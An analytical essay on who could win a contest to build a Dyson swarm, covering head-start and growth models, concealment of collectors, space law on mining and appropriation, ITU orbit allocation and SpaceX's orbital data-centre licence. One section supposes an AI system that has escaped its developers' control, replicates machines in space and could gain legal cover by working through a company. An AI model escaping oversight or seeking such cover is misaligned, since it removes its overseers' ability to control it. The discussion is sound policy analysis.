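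Stone attributes the imbalance to a feedback loop that "kicks in at the end". The absolute gap does open up late, and its size matters. Nobody would worry if one actor had five square kilometres of collectors and its rival had one, but they might if the leader captured five-sixths of the Sun's light and the rival one-sixth. The relative gap, however, exists from the start. It would even shrink after the leader ran out of room, if the rival still had material to build with.

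### Rivals who grow faster

The formula assumes equal doubling times, and even a slight difference between them changes the result a great deal. A full swarm takes about 55 doublings from a first square kilometre, so small differences in speed add up. A leader that doubles every eight months and starts a year early has a lead of 1.5 doublings. A rival with a doubling time 3% shorter would catch up by the end. A rival that doubled every seven months would overtake the leader after eight years and finish with about 98% of the swarm.

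A late starter may well be faster, since it can see which designs worked. But the leader can improve too, because its machines can switch to building a better model, and it would lose its lead only if it failed to keep up for a long time. Whether it keeps up depends largely on why it started first. A leader that started early because it had the best AI would probably keep improving its factories faster than its rivals, but one that started early because it was willing to spend more might not.

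An actor can also lose access to sunlight more easily than it can lose an asteroid. Stone notes that an actor can shade a rival's collectors by building its own closer to the Sun, so a later actor with a better design might overtake the first.

Military planners also worry that they use the phrase "first mover" to mean several different things. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, a report by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes four kinds of first move by how long each takes to achieve its aim. The last column of the table applies these categories to a contest for the Sun.

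| First to | Time needed | Example in space | In a contest for the Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovate and invest | Years to decades | GPS | Building the first self-copying factory |
| Reveal | Months to years | Russia's co-orbital anti-satellite weapon | Showing rivals a working factory to discourage them |
| Maneuver | Days to months | US satellites that approach and inspect others | Moving machines to the best asteroids or orbits |
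| Employ | Hours to days | Hypothetical | Attacking a rival's collectors |

The head-start formula applies only to being first to innovate or invest. Putting robots on every asteroid, as in Shulman's example, is a maneuver, and a leader that used its energy to destroy a rival would be the first to use a weapon. An actor could be first in one of these ways without gaining anything in the others.

McClintock and colleagues also say that an actor should compare going first with waiting, not with its rival's position. A leader could finish ahead of everyone and still do worse than if it had waited a year for better machines. They observe that a visible first move gives the other side information, which sometimes leaves the second mover better off.

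Past examples suggest that technological leads are often short. The United States benefited greatly from GPS and satellite communications, but adversaries learned to jam both cheaply. It revealed its stealth aircraft in 1980, and Russia and China later developed similar technology and ways to weaken the American advantage. GPS satellites also can't build more satellites, so a country that waited ten years to launch its own could catch up with less money and trouble than the pioneer. With self-replicating industry, however, the leader grows every year that a latecomer waits, so the latecomer needs much better machines to overtake it.

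### Would rivals really start late?

One of Stone's readers objected that no one would get a head start. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and would have to expand immediately or fall hopelessly behind. The reader compared waiting a year to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. The reader agreed that a one-year gap would be decisive and concluded that no capable faction would allow one.

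This argument is convincing only for actors who already have the technology, since they can all do the same arithmetic. For other rivals, L in the formula is mostly the time they need to develop or copy the technology, plus the time they need to get launch capacity and equipment in space. Stone imagines one or two asteroid-mining companies that, after years of building up infrastructure and claims, begin making solar panels about five years before anyone else. At an eight-month doubling time, that lead would give them 99.5% of the total. But keeping that lead would require governments to watch for five years without building anything of their own.

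Stone suggests that others might not notice the collectors being built. The builder could pass for an ordinary mining company and say that the panels only powered its mines. Millimetre-thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be almost invisible to telescopes, and collectors on the far side of the Sun would be hidden by its glare. Stone gives this concealment only about a 20% chance of working, and even then only briefly, but thinks a short time might be enough.

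Even 20% seems high for hiding the collectors themselves. A collector has to face the Sun to work, and from the middle of the asteroid belt, Earth never appears more than about 22 degrees from the Sun, so a working collector there always has nearly its full face turned toward Earth. Mirrors could direct reflected light elsewhere, but the collected power would still end up as heat, which infrared telescopes can detect. Collectors on the far side of the Sun could be found too, since NASA's STEREO spacecraft have already travelled there and any worried government could send a telescope.

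The size of the collectors also affects how easily they could be detected. If the first array covered one square kilometre, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, an 80-fold increase would give the collectors the same cross-section as an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which astronomers find easily. If that area were split into ten thousand separate panels, each about 90 metres on a side, each panel would be much harder to spot. But somebody would already have had to develop the technology and launch the first machines, and another of Stone's readers pointed out that an effort larger than Apollo would be conspicuous.

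A company could more realistically hide its purpose than its panels. Rivals might see a growing mining business and disagree for years about whether it was a threat. If the company doubled in size every eight months, it would become 2.8 times larger during each year they disagreed.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

An actor might also gain a lasting lead before leaving Earth. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Ordinary exponential growth would not be enough. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both keep growing at the same rate, that ratio will stay the same.

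Davidson expects growth to become superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. In his simplest model an economy grows at a rate proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Take two economies that start at 60 and 40. By the time the larger reaches 600, the smaller has reached only 100. When the larger is at 6,000, the smaller is at 118, and it never gets past 120 before the larger one's output becomes infinite. No real economy would follow the curve that far, but a moderate lead in size could become overwhelming even if both countries started on the same day.

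The model treats each country as if it were alone. Countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, and with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

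No country makes everything it needs, and computer chips depend on specialised firms in many places. Davidson doesn't think this dependence would stop a determined leader. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, but the leader still has the largest share and outgrows the rest. If economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon recover the lost output. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

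A bloc that left everyone else behind might worry that some of its members would later do the same to the rest. If 51 of 100 equal owners could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop a region from breaking away.

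Davidson is much less sure that the leader could keep its technology from leaking to rivals. Copying a technology is easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the output of a system that the leader sells. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by helping foreign firms, such as German ones, build robots in their own countries. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson tentatively thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology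 from spreading. He thinks this would most likely be done by a US-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

In the LessWrong thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter replied that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research. Foreign governments would have nobody to recruit because no humans would hold the important secrets, and a country with better AI could defend itself better against hackers. The commenter thought even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

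This helps protect secrets that stay inside a data centre, although a thief who copied the AI system itself might get all of them at once. It doesn't protect products on sale, which rivals can buy and study. A factory on Mercury would not need to sell its machines, and rivals could not easily get hold of one. Technology might therefore spread more slowly from an industry in space than from one on Earth, at least once the leader's suppliers on Earth were no longer involved.

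A single company could keep secrets more easily than a country full of competing firms. Davidson considers a company with $1 trillion of factories and machines and a monopoly on the best AI. If its factories and machines doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital he attributes to the rest of the world. He calls this plausible but unlikely, since the company would also have to keep the government from intervening. If doubling took a year, it would have to hold off both the government and competitors for nine years.

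### What space adds to a lead on Earth

Davidson thinks space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gave a country 90% of world output. Once its technology reached the limits of what is possible, other countries would catch up and its share would fall. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, it would keep its share even after they caught up.

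Space could also enlarge a lead, but only if the division of resources favoured whoever was ahead. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the solar system. If countries entered space at the same time, in proportion to their economies, and grew equally fast, that country would end up with 60%. To reach 90%, it would have to multiply its advantage over the rest of the world by six, which by the head-start formula takes a head start of about 2.6 doublings. That is about 21 months if the doubling time is eight months, or 11 weeks if it is one month.

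In a comment to Stone, Davidson doubted that space would add much. He guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that superexponential growth would produce a decisive strategic advantage before anyone needed to leave. His model, if correct, supports this. Waste heat limits energy use on Earth to about 12 more doublings, and a leading country that started with 51% of total output would have more than 99% after its output doubled that many times. The main doubt is whether growth would stay superexponential for that long while rivals copied the leader's technology.

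Stone replied that space might also have first-mover advantages, for instance if a leader could shut rivals out, and that growth on Earth might eventually slow relative to the building of a swarm. Stone did not rule out that the contest for the Sun would matter very little. Stone also answered the reader who expected every capable actor to start at once, listing conditions under which a trailing country might still overtake the leader by moving into space. The country might already have mining and manufacturing there, face rivals too busy surviving to invest, spend far more than others would accept, or build up slowly and secretly. Stone conceded to the same reader that a much more intelligent AI on Earth might defeat the owner of a swarm.

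### From size to control

A larger economy doesn't guarantee control over other countries. Russia's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates, yet its nuclear weapons make attacking it extremely dangerous. Shulman argues that a large enough industrial lead could remove this protection. The leader might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile and send swarms of tiny drones to find and sabotage the weapons before launch. A country one or two years behind might then be unable to resist at all.

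That argument is much stronger for a lead of 4,096 to one than for Stone's five to one. Even a lead of about 100 to one takes nearly seven doublings, or a head start of more than four years with a doubling time of eight months and less than seven months with a doubling time of one month. Slower growth would also leave the leader weak for a long time. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, a swarm would need ten or eleven years to produce as much power as humanity used in 2019, and until then most of the owner's strength would be on Earth, within rivals' reach.

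## What space law says about taking and owning

The main rules on owning things in space come from the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, usually called the Outer Space Treaty. According to *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023), it had 115 parties, including every country capable of spaceflight. Six of the treaty's seventeen articles matter most for a contest over the solar system.

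| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| I | All states may freely use outer space and have free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Use must benefit all countries. |
| II | No state may appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or in any other way. |
| VI | A state answers for what its agencies and companies do in space, and must authorise and supervise the companies. |
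| VII | A state that launches an object, arranges the launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage the object does to other states or their people. |
| VIII | The state that registers an object keeps control of it in space, and its owner keeps ownership, even if the object lands or stands on a celestial body. |
| IX | States must act with due regard to each other's interests, and must consult before activities that could harmfully interfere with others' activities in space. |

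Article II, the rule of non-appropriation, mentions only "national" appropriation, but people ordinarily understand the Treaty to exclude both state and private appropriation of the Moon's surface (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016, *The Peaks of Eternal Light*). A company's title to land is worth little unless a state upholds it, and a state that upheld its own company's claim to a crater would be treating the crater as its own to give away.

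Under space law, nobody can own a place in space. A miner might still own a tonne of nickel without owning the asteroid it came from, much as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the ocean. An actor might also occupy a place for so long that nobody else can use it, while claiming to own only its equipment.

Nelson and Schuman, in *Return to the Moon*, argue that the Treaty forbids lunar claims but in practice permits exclusive use. Under Article VIII, a state keeps control of its equipment. Article XII opens its stations to visitors from other states, but only after reasonable notice, and Article IX obliges others to consult before they interfere. Equipment has to stand somewhere, so Nelson and Schuman conclude that occupying ground can't by itself count as appropriation. How long an occupation could last before it did count is an open question. Apollo landers have stood on the Moon for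 more than fifty years, but they haven't tested the limit because nobody else has yet wanted those sites.

Elvis and colleagues imagine a solar telescope on a lunar peak that gets almost constant sunlight. The telescope would work only if nobody disturbed it, so its owner would in effect hold the whole peak. Shulman's leader, with robots on all the asteroids, would be in a similar position. It would own the robots but not the asteroids, and rivals would have to act with due regard for the robots. But the leader would owe the same regard to states that wanted to use the asteroids, and Article IX does not give existing uses priority over planned ones.

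### Whether mining counts as appropriation

The Treaty has no article on mining. *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids* (2019) points out that the Treaty does not define "national appropriation" or distinguish owning a celestial body from earning money from it. Governments have drawn opposite conclusions about mining.

The United States and its partners hold that mining is part of the free use that Article I guarantees. Using water and ore generally means consuming them, and on this reading Article II protects only the ground they come from. Past practice gives this view some support, because the United States and the Soviet Union both brought Moon rocks home and treated them as their own, and few governments objected.

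Russia takes a more restrictive view. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *For All Mankind?* (2023) reports that Russia, in a meeting of the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee, criticised attempts to use national law to legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals. China has also disputed the American interpretation. The restrictive reading relies on Article II, which rules out appropriation "by means of use" as well as by claims of sovereignty. A government that lets a company sell lunar ice gives that company an exclusive right to something that belonged to no one, and it is hard to see how this benefits all countries.

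The permissive reading is more convincing for small amounts. If any consumption were appropriation, astronauts who melted lunar ice for drinking water would put their government in breach of the Treaty. The reading becomes less convincing as quantities grow, because a few hundred kilograms of rock, taken mostly for scientific study, are a poor precedent for selling billions of tonnes.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

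Congress adopted the permissive reading in a 2015 act, now in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title. American citizens and companies that recover a space resource commercially may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it. A space resource is any non-living resource in its natural place in outer space, including water and minerals. The right covers only what they have obtained, and only in accordance with America's international obligations. The act also disclaims American ownership of any celestial body. In a 2020 executive order, President Trump stated that the United States does not view outer space as a global commons, and rejected the Moon Agreement, a 1979 treaty with few parties.

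Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017 and offered mining companies financial incentives to incorporate there. A 2019 law in the United Arab Emirates provided for permits to extract and trade space resources. Japan followed in 2021. Hoffman, in *The Hague Building Blocks*, summarises Japan's rule as giving resources to whoever intends to own them, though the miner also needs a government permit.

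None of these laws can bind another country, but companies can use them to raise money, sell what they extract and defend their title in court at home. The American act sets no limit on how much one company may take.

The United States has also sought international support through NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for exploring the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids. Section 10 commits signatories to the view that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" means that some extraction could still count as appropriation. Signatories also promise to inform the UN Secretary-General about their mining. NASA (2026) counted 76 signatories in late September. In October Vietnam became the 78th, according to NASA.

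This support has some legal weight, because courts and governments can interpret a treaty in light of later practice if that practice shows that the parties agree. Russia's and China's objections show that not all the parties do. The Accords themselves are also a political commitment for civil space agencies and are not legally binding.

### A company that dismantles an asteroid

Suppose a company mines an asteroid one kilometre across until nothing is left. If the rock were twice as dense as water, the company would remove about a billion tonnes. On the restrictive reading, its government would break the Treaty by allowing the first sale. On the permissive reading, the company would own each load as it came out, and so could end up owning all of the asteroid's material without ever having owned the asteroid.

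The 2015 act does not clearly settle this case. It defines an asteroid resource as one found "on or within a single asteroid", which suggests something less than the whole. But The Space Review argues that the definition of a space resource is loose enough to include land. That reading would conflict with Article II, and the act grants only rights consistent with America's treaty obligations.

The best argument against the company is that Article I guarantees free access to celestial bodies, and nobody can have access to one that no longer exists. The company's lawyers could reply that the Treaty never defines "celestial body", and that a rock small enough for machines to take apart is not one. Other countries would also lose very little, because the belt has more than a million asteroids of that size. The same defence would be absurd for Ceres, which contains more than a third of the belt's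 mass. The Treaty sets no threshold between these cases, and a company that dismantled a million small asteroids one at a time could use the same argument for each.

### A ring that takes a tenth of the Sun's light

Rules written for minerals are hard to apply to sunlight. The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group, a non-governmental body that met from 2016 to 2020 to propose an international framework, excluded energy from the Sun from its draft definition of a space resource, along with satellite orbits and radio spectrum. A definition that Luxembourg and the Netherlands (2024) submitted to the UN covers non-living resources that someone can extract or recover "in situ", or in place, which does not describe sunlight well because light is always moving.

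None of these texts clearly gives anyone title to sunlight, but the owner of a collector doesn't need title to use it. Satellite operators already use sunlight freely and keep the electricity. According to *Who Owns the Night Sky?* (Ayers, 2026), the Californian startup Reflect Orbital plans to sell the light itself. It is preparing to launch a mirror 18 metres on a side to shine sunlight onto the dark side of Earth for a fee, and hopes to have more than 50,000 mirrors by 2035. It has filed with the Federal Communications Commission, the American agency that licenses satellites' radio transmissions.

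A ring around the Sun would be different because it could deprive others of light. Suppose its collectors orbit at Mercury's distance and stop all the light that reaches them. The share of the Sun's output that falls within an angle θ above and below the ring's plane is sin θ, so a ring that catches a tenth must extend 5.7 degrees each way, which makes it about 11.6 million kilometres tall. If it lay in the plane of Earth's orbit, it would keep Earth and every planet farther out in permanent shadow, even though nine-tenths of the Sun's light would still pass above and below it. If the ring stood at right angles to that plane, Earth would pass through its shadow twice a year, for about 12 days each time. A careful owner could leave gaps or place the ring beyond Earth's orbit.

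The duty to consult under Article IX concerns interference with other states' activities in space, so it would protect their satellites, but not their farms, from shading. Article VII does cover damage on Earth, though it is unclear whether a shadow counts as damage caused by an object. Other states would have a stronger case under general international law, which applies to space under Article III and obliges states not to cause serious harm to each other's territory.

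A ring that shaded nobody would be much harder to challenge. Its owner could argue that each collector was only using an orbit and that rivals were free to use the others. But Article II rules out appropriation by occupation, and a permanent ring might completely occupy the best orbits. Power Magazine notes that non-appropriation does not prevent "de facto exclusion through sheer volume" in orbits around Earth, where no binding rule limits the number of satellites in an orbital shell. The Treaty sets no such limit around the Sun either, and sending power by laser would not require filing for radio frequencies.

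### Machines with no state behind them

Article VI requires the "appropriate" state to supervise each private operator. An AI system that had escaped its developers' control might have no such state. The state that launched the system's first machines would still be liable for the damage they caused, and the state that registered them would still have legal control over them, whether or not it could control them in practice.

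These links would weaken as the machines made copies of themselves. Articles VII and VIII concern objects that somebody has launched, and a machine built in orbit from asteroid metal may not qualify. The Hague group's draft distinguishes a "space object", which comes from Earth, from a "space product", which is made in space at least partly from space resources. After ten doublings, 99.9% of the machinery would be space products. A company's swarm would raise the same difficulty, but the company's government would still be responsible for it under Article VI.

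The Treaty binds only states, so an AI system with no state could not breach it. The Treaty's duty of due regard is owed to other states, and the American mining act protects only American citizens and companies, so neither would protect the system. Governments would therefore be free to remove its machines as long as they didn't harm other states, though they might be unable to if the machines were stronger than their own forces. An AI system could get more legal protection by working through a company, because the American act covers companies organised under American law and contains no test of who or what makes their decisions.

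### Whether a Dyson swarm is legal today

Stone claims that using a Dyson swarm to seize power is currently "completely legal", because every stage of construction has a precedent. American law allows companies to mine asteroids. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back asteroid samples with little protest, and the Parker Solar Probe already collects solar energy in orbit around the Sun.

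Stone is right about small swarms, since nothing in the Treaty forbids solar collectors around the Sun and states may generally do what international law does not prohibit. The precedents are much weaker for a large swarm. The two asteroid missions together returned about 127 grams, while even the lightest full swarm at Earth's distance would need about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms. To obtain that material, its builder would have to rely on the disputed reading of Article II, and a private builder would also need its government's permission. The Accords would help with the mining but not with the swarm. *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* explains that they apply only in listed places, which do not include orbits around the Sun.

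Whether "seizing power" is legal also depends on how it is done. Using the swarm to attack or threaten rivals would be illegal, because Article III applies the UN Charter, including its ban on force, to space. An owner who grew far richer than everyone else without shading or obstructing them would probably break no clear rule.

### What happens to a state that breaks the rules

The Treaty creates no court, inspectors or penalties. Article IX lets a worried state request consultations but not veto a project. The right to visit other states' facilities applies on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it would not extend to free-floating collectors in orbit.

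Any party can leave the Treaty on one year's notice. An industry that doubles every eight months grows only 2.8-fold in a year, so a state that gave notice when it launched its first machines would be out long before its swarm was large. Many lawyers think non-appropriation has become customary law, which would still bind a state that left, but other states would have to enforce it themselves. A state could also avoid a new treaty limit on swarms, because under Article XV amendments bind only the parties that accept them.

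Claims for damage have occasionally led to payment. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about 6 million Canadian dollars and settled for 3 million. But a country that merely missed its chance at an asteroid would struggle to show any damage.

Governments have much more power over their own companies. They can refuse licences, impose fines and seize assets, as long as the company depends on launch sites, banks or customers on Earth. But they may not want to. The 2015 act instructs the president to promote commercial mining and discourage government barriers to it, and a strict government might lose its companies to one that offers incentives, as Luxembourg does.

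## Orbits and radio frequencies around Earth

No government can own an orbit, but governments have shared out orbits around Earth for more than fifty years through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). This United Nations agency registers which countries may use which radio frequencies in which orbits. It has dealt with real shortages and with countries that asked for far more than they could use. Its record is the best available evidence of how states behave when they want the same places in space.

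### Why orbits run short

A geostationary satellite circles above the equator at a height of 35,786 kilometres, where one orbit takes as long as one turn of the Earth. It stays above the same spot, so a fixed dish on the ground can always point at it. Only one ring around the planet has this property. The ring is about 265,000 kilometres long, which leaves plenty of room for the satellites, but their signals can interfere with each other. If neighbouring satellites use the same frequencies to serve the same region, they need to be roughly two degrees apart for ordinary dishes to receive one without interference from the next, and at that spacing the ring holds only about 180. Satellites that use different frequencies or serve different regions can sit closer together.

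Satellites in low orbits, up to about 2,000 kilometres, can offer faster connections because their signals travel a shorter distance. Each one crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service takes hundreds or thousands of them. Operators arrange them in shells, thin layers of satellites at nearly the same height. Two constellations that use the same frequencies interfere whenever their satellites line up as seen from a dish. Operators also have to keep satellites in the same shell from hitting each other.

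Orbits with almost constant sunlight are scarcer still. A dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so its satellites are rarely in Earth's shadow. At a height of 850 kilometres, it is a ring about 45,000 kilometres long, with room for about 4,500 satellites spaced ten kilometres apart. Operators can add rings at other heights and slightly different angles, but the total room is still much less than in low orbit as a whole.

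### How a country obtains frequencies

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a company has to apply through one. The government describes the planned satellites, their orbits and their frequencies, and in most of the important commercial bands the date of the filing sets its priority. The government then has to negotiate with countries that filed earlier and whose systems might suffer interference. They may agree on weaker signals, different beam directions or more distance between satellites. Once the ITU has entered the system in its register, later systems have to protect it from interference. The government must start using the frequencies within seven years of filing or lose its priority.

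Filing for orbits and frequencies costs very little compared with building satellites, so applicants have reason to file early and ask for a lot. The Space Review's *The LEO toll road*, an essay critical of large constellations, describes the result as a land grab by "paper constellations" that may never launch. Rwanda filed for 337,320 satellites on behalf of a startup. Critics of SpaceX, the rocket company that runs the Starlink internet satellites, say it filed for tens of thousands of extra satellites to block competitors.

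In 2019 the ITU's members agreed on deadlines for launching large constellations. A country must have a tenth of a constellation's satellites in orbit within nine years of filing, half within 12 years and all of them within 14. A country that misses a deadline keeps rights to a smaller constellation, in proportion to what it has launched. The Space Review's essay objects that this rewards operators for launching quickly to keep their rights, even if the satellites do not work.

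### The Bogotá Declaration

Countries without satellites saw the problem with first come, first served long before anyone planned large constellations. In December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and several other countries on the equator issued the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary ring above their territory. They argued that because the ring exists due to Earth's gravity, it is a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space. Anyone stationing a satellite in those parts would need their permission. They called the parts above the high seas the common heritage of mankind, meaning that humanity owned them jointly and an international regime should govern their use.

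The physical argument was weak, because the gravity that holds a satellite in orbit comes from the whole Earth and not from the ground below it. Countries with satellites replied that the ring was clearly in outer space, where the 1967 treaty rules out national claims. Several of the claimants had not ratified the treaty, but they could not remove a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, and operators kept launching without asking them. Colombia's constitution still lists a segment of the ring as part of the country.

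The claim reflected a fair complaint that rich countries would take the best positions before poor ones could afford a satellite. The ITU's members partly addressed this complaint. In 1982 they amended the ITU's rule on fair access to the ring to include the needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries. In 1988 they adopted a plan that gave every member at least one geostationary position, with 800 megahertz of bandwidth in each direction, to use whenever it was ready. An earlier plan had divided up positions for satellite television in much of the world.

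Reserving positions this way took fairly little from countries that already had satellites, since the plan covered only certain frequency bands and left the others open to whoever filed first. A frequency also does not degrade if it goes unused while its holder raises money for a satellite. But many countries still have no satellite of their own to put in their position, and the ITU has no similar plan for constellations in low orbit.

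### Who is in orbit now

About 17,000 satellites were operating in late November 2026, according to TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world*. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) puts Starlink at just over 11,000, nearly two-thirds of that total. Early in the year, Scientific American counted about 14,000 satellites, of which 9,300 to 9,600 were SpaceX's. The total has since grown by about a fifth, while the company's share has stayed about the same.

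The plans are far larger than what is in orbit.

| System | Behind it | Satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink, second generation | SpaceX | 15,000 | US approval, partly launched |
| Starlink for mobile phones | SpaceX | 15,000 | US approval, October 2026 |
| Guowang | Chinese state | Nearly 13,000 | Partly launched |
| Qianfan | Chinese state-backed company | Over 15,000 | Partly launched |
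| CTC-1 and CTC-2 | China | 193,428 | Filed with the ITU, December 2025 |
| Cinnamon-937 | Rwanda, for a startup | 337,320 | Filed with the ITU |
| Starmind | SpaceX | Up to 1 million | Conditional US approval, November 2026 |

Together these systems would have about 1.6 million satellites, more than 90 times as many as operate today. In January, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) raised the authorized total of second-generation Starlink satellites to 15,000 (FCC, 2026). The trade publication SatNews (2026) reported the October approval.

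### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 kilometres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the application's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. If each satellite drew 100 kilowatts, a million would use about half a percent as much power as humanity does. The system's power use would then have to double almost 52 more times to match the Sun's whole output.

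The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. It rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, which had raised concerns about collisions and failed disposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that the application drew more than 1,500 public comments and that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is still waiting for approval of its own orbital data centres.

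The FCC's approval has limits. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and the order permits radio only for backup and emergency control, according to tradingcenter.it's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026). SpaceX must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference, and it can't demand protection from interference by other licensed operators. The FCC accepted its debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, where drag from the thin air brings dead satellites down within years. Higher up, they can stay in orbit for decades or much longer.

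That condition may apply to every satellite in the system. *Орбита не резиновая* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, says SpaceX now plans 998,240 satellites in four layers between 686 and 1,002 kilometres. If that range is right, SpaceX can't deploy any of them until the FCC approves a further application. TechRadar gives a range that starts at 500 kilometres, which would let SpaceX deploy some of them without that approval.

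SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive deadlines altogether, but the order sets four. They are spaced the same as the ITU's but run from the date of the licence instead of the date of filing.

| Stage | ITU, after filing | Older FCC rule, after licence | Starmind licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | 7 years | | November 2033 |
| 10% | 9 years | | November 2035 |
| 50% | 12 years | 6 years | November 2038 |
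| 100% | 14 years | 9 years | November 2040 |

If SpaceX misses a deadline, it loses the authorisation. The last deadline is extremely demanding because satellites of this kind last about five years. SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 a year just to keep a million working, which is almost 12 times the total number of satellites operating today.

### Whether computing belongs in orbit

The main attraction of orbit is energy. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, calculates that a solar panel in a dawn-dusk orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. The orbiting panel also needs little battery storage, and its owner avoids waiting years for a grid connection, a delay that increasingly holds up new data centres on the ground.

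Launch is the main expense. Forethought estimates that it now costs about $1,500 per kilogram, and compares the five-year cost of one gigawatt of computing at lower launch prices. Chips and related hardware cost $25.6 billion in every case.

| Data centre | Total cost | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, grid power | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
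| Earth, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

At a launch price of $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit is only 5% cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth. At $50 it is 18% cheaper, but that case also assumes that engineers cut the mass of the equipment by more than half. Free sunlight has a limited effect on the total cost because most of the money goes on chips.

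Small errors could therefore reverse the result. Nobody would repair broken chips in orbit, and Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity would fail each year. That would leave 62% working after five years, and the owner would need nearly 40% more launches and supporting equipment to make up for it. A commenter in the forum thread *Will we really put data centers in space* thought it generous to assume that chips fail no faster in space. The commenter also pointed out that the $4 billion budgeted for satellite hardware has to pay for engines, guidance, laser links, batteries and testing. If that hardware cost 50% more, the advantage at $100 per kilogram would disappear. The consultancy BCG estimates that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth today, and thinks they are unlikely ever to compete on cost.

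On paper, cooling is a smaller obstacle than many people assume. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, and "it's really hard to get the heat off," the engineer Ariel Ekblaw said in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, shedding a gigawatt would take 77,000 tonnes of radiators, or more than 500 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket. Forethought expects lightweight carbon-fibre panels to shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the number of flights to between 19 and 39. Engineers have tested the materials but have never deployed such radiators on this scale.

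Almost everything else depends on Starship. Forethought calculates that launches would cost about $93 per kilogram if each stage of the rocket flew ten times, and $51 if each flew 25 times. When the report came out in May, SpaceX had caught and reflown a booster but had never caught an upper stage. The Los Angeles Times reported that by late November SpaceX had caught an upper stage at its Texas launchpad, the day after the booster exploded. This is progress, but routine reuse is still some way off.

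Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but could receive much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. In its slow scenario, 18 Starships make 1,095 flights in 2031 and carry about 4 gigawatts of data centres into orbit, when data centres on Earth may already have added 100. The judgement about 2030 seems right, since SpaceX expects to begin launching as early as 2028, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, and has warned investors that the business may never be viable. But Forethought's forecast leaves out transformative AI. An intelligence explosion could enormously increase demand for computing and speed up rocket production, though chip factory capacity might then be the limit.

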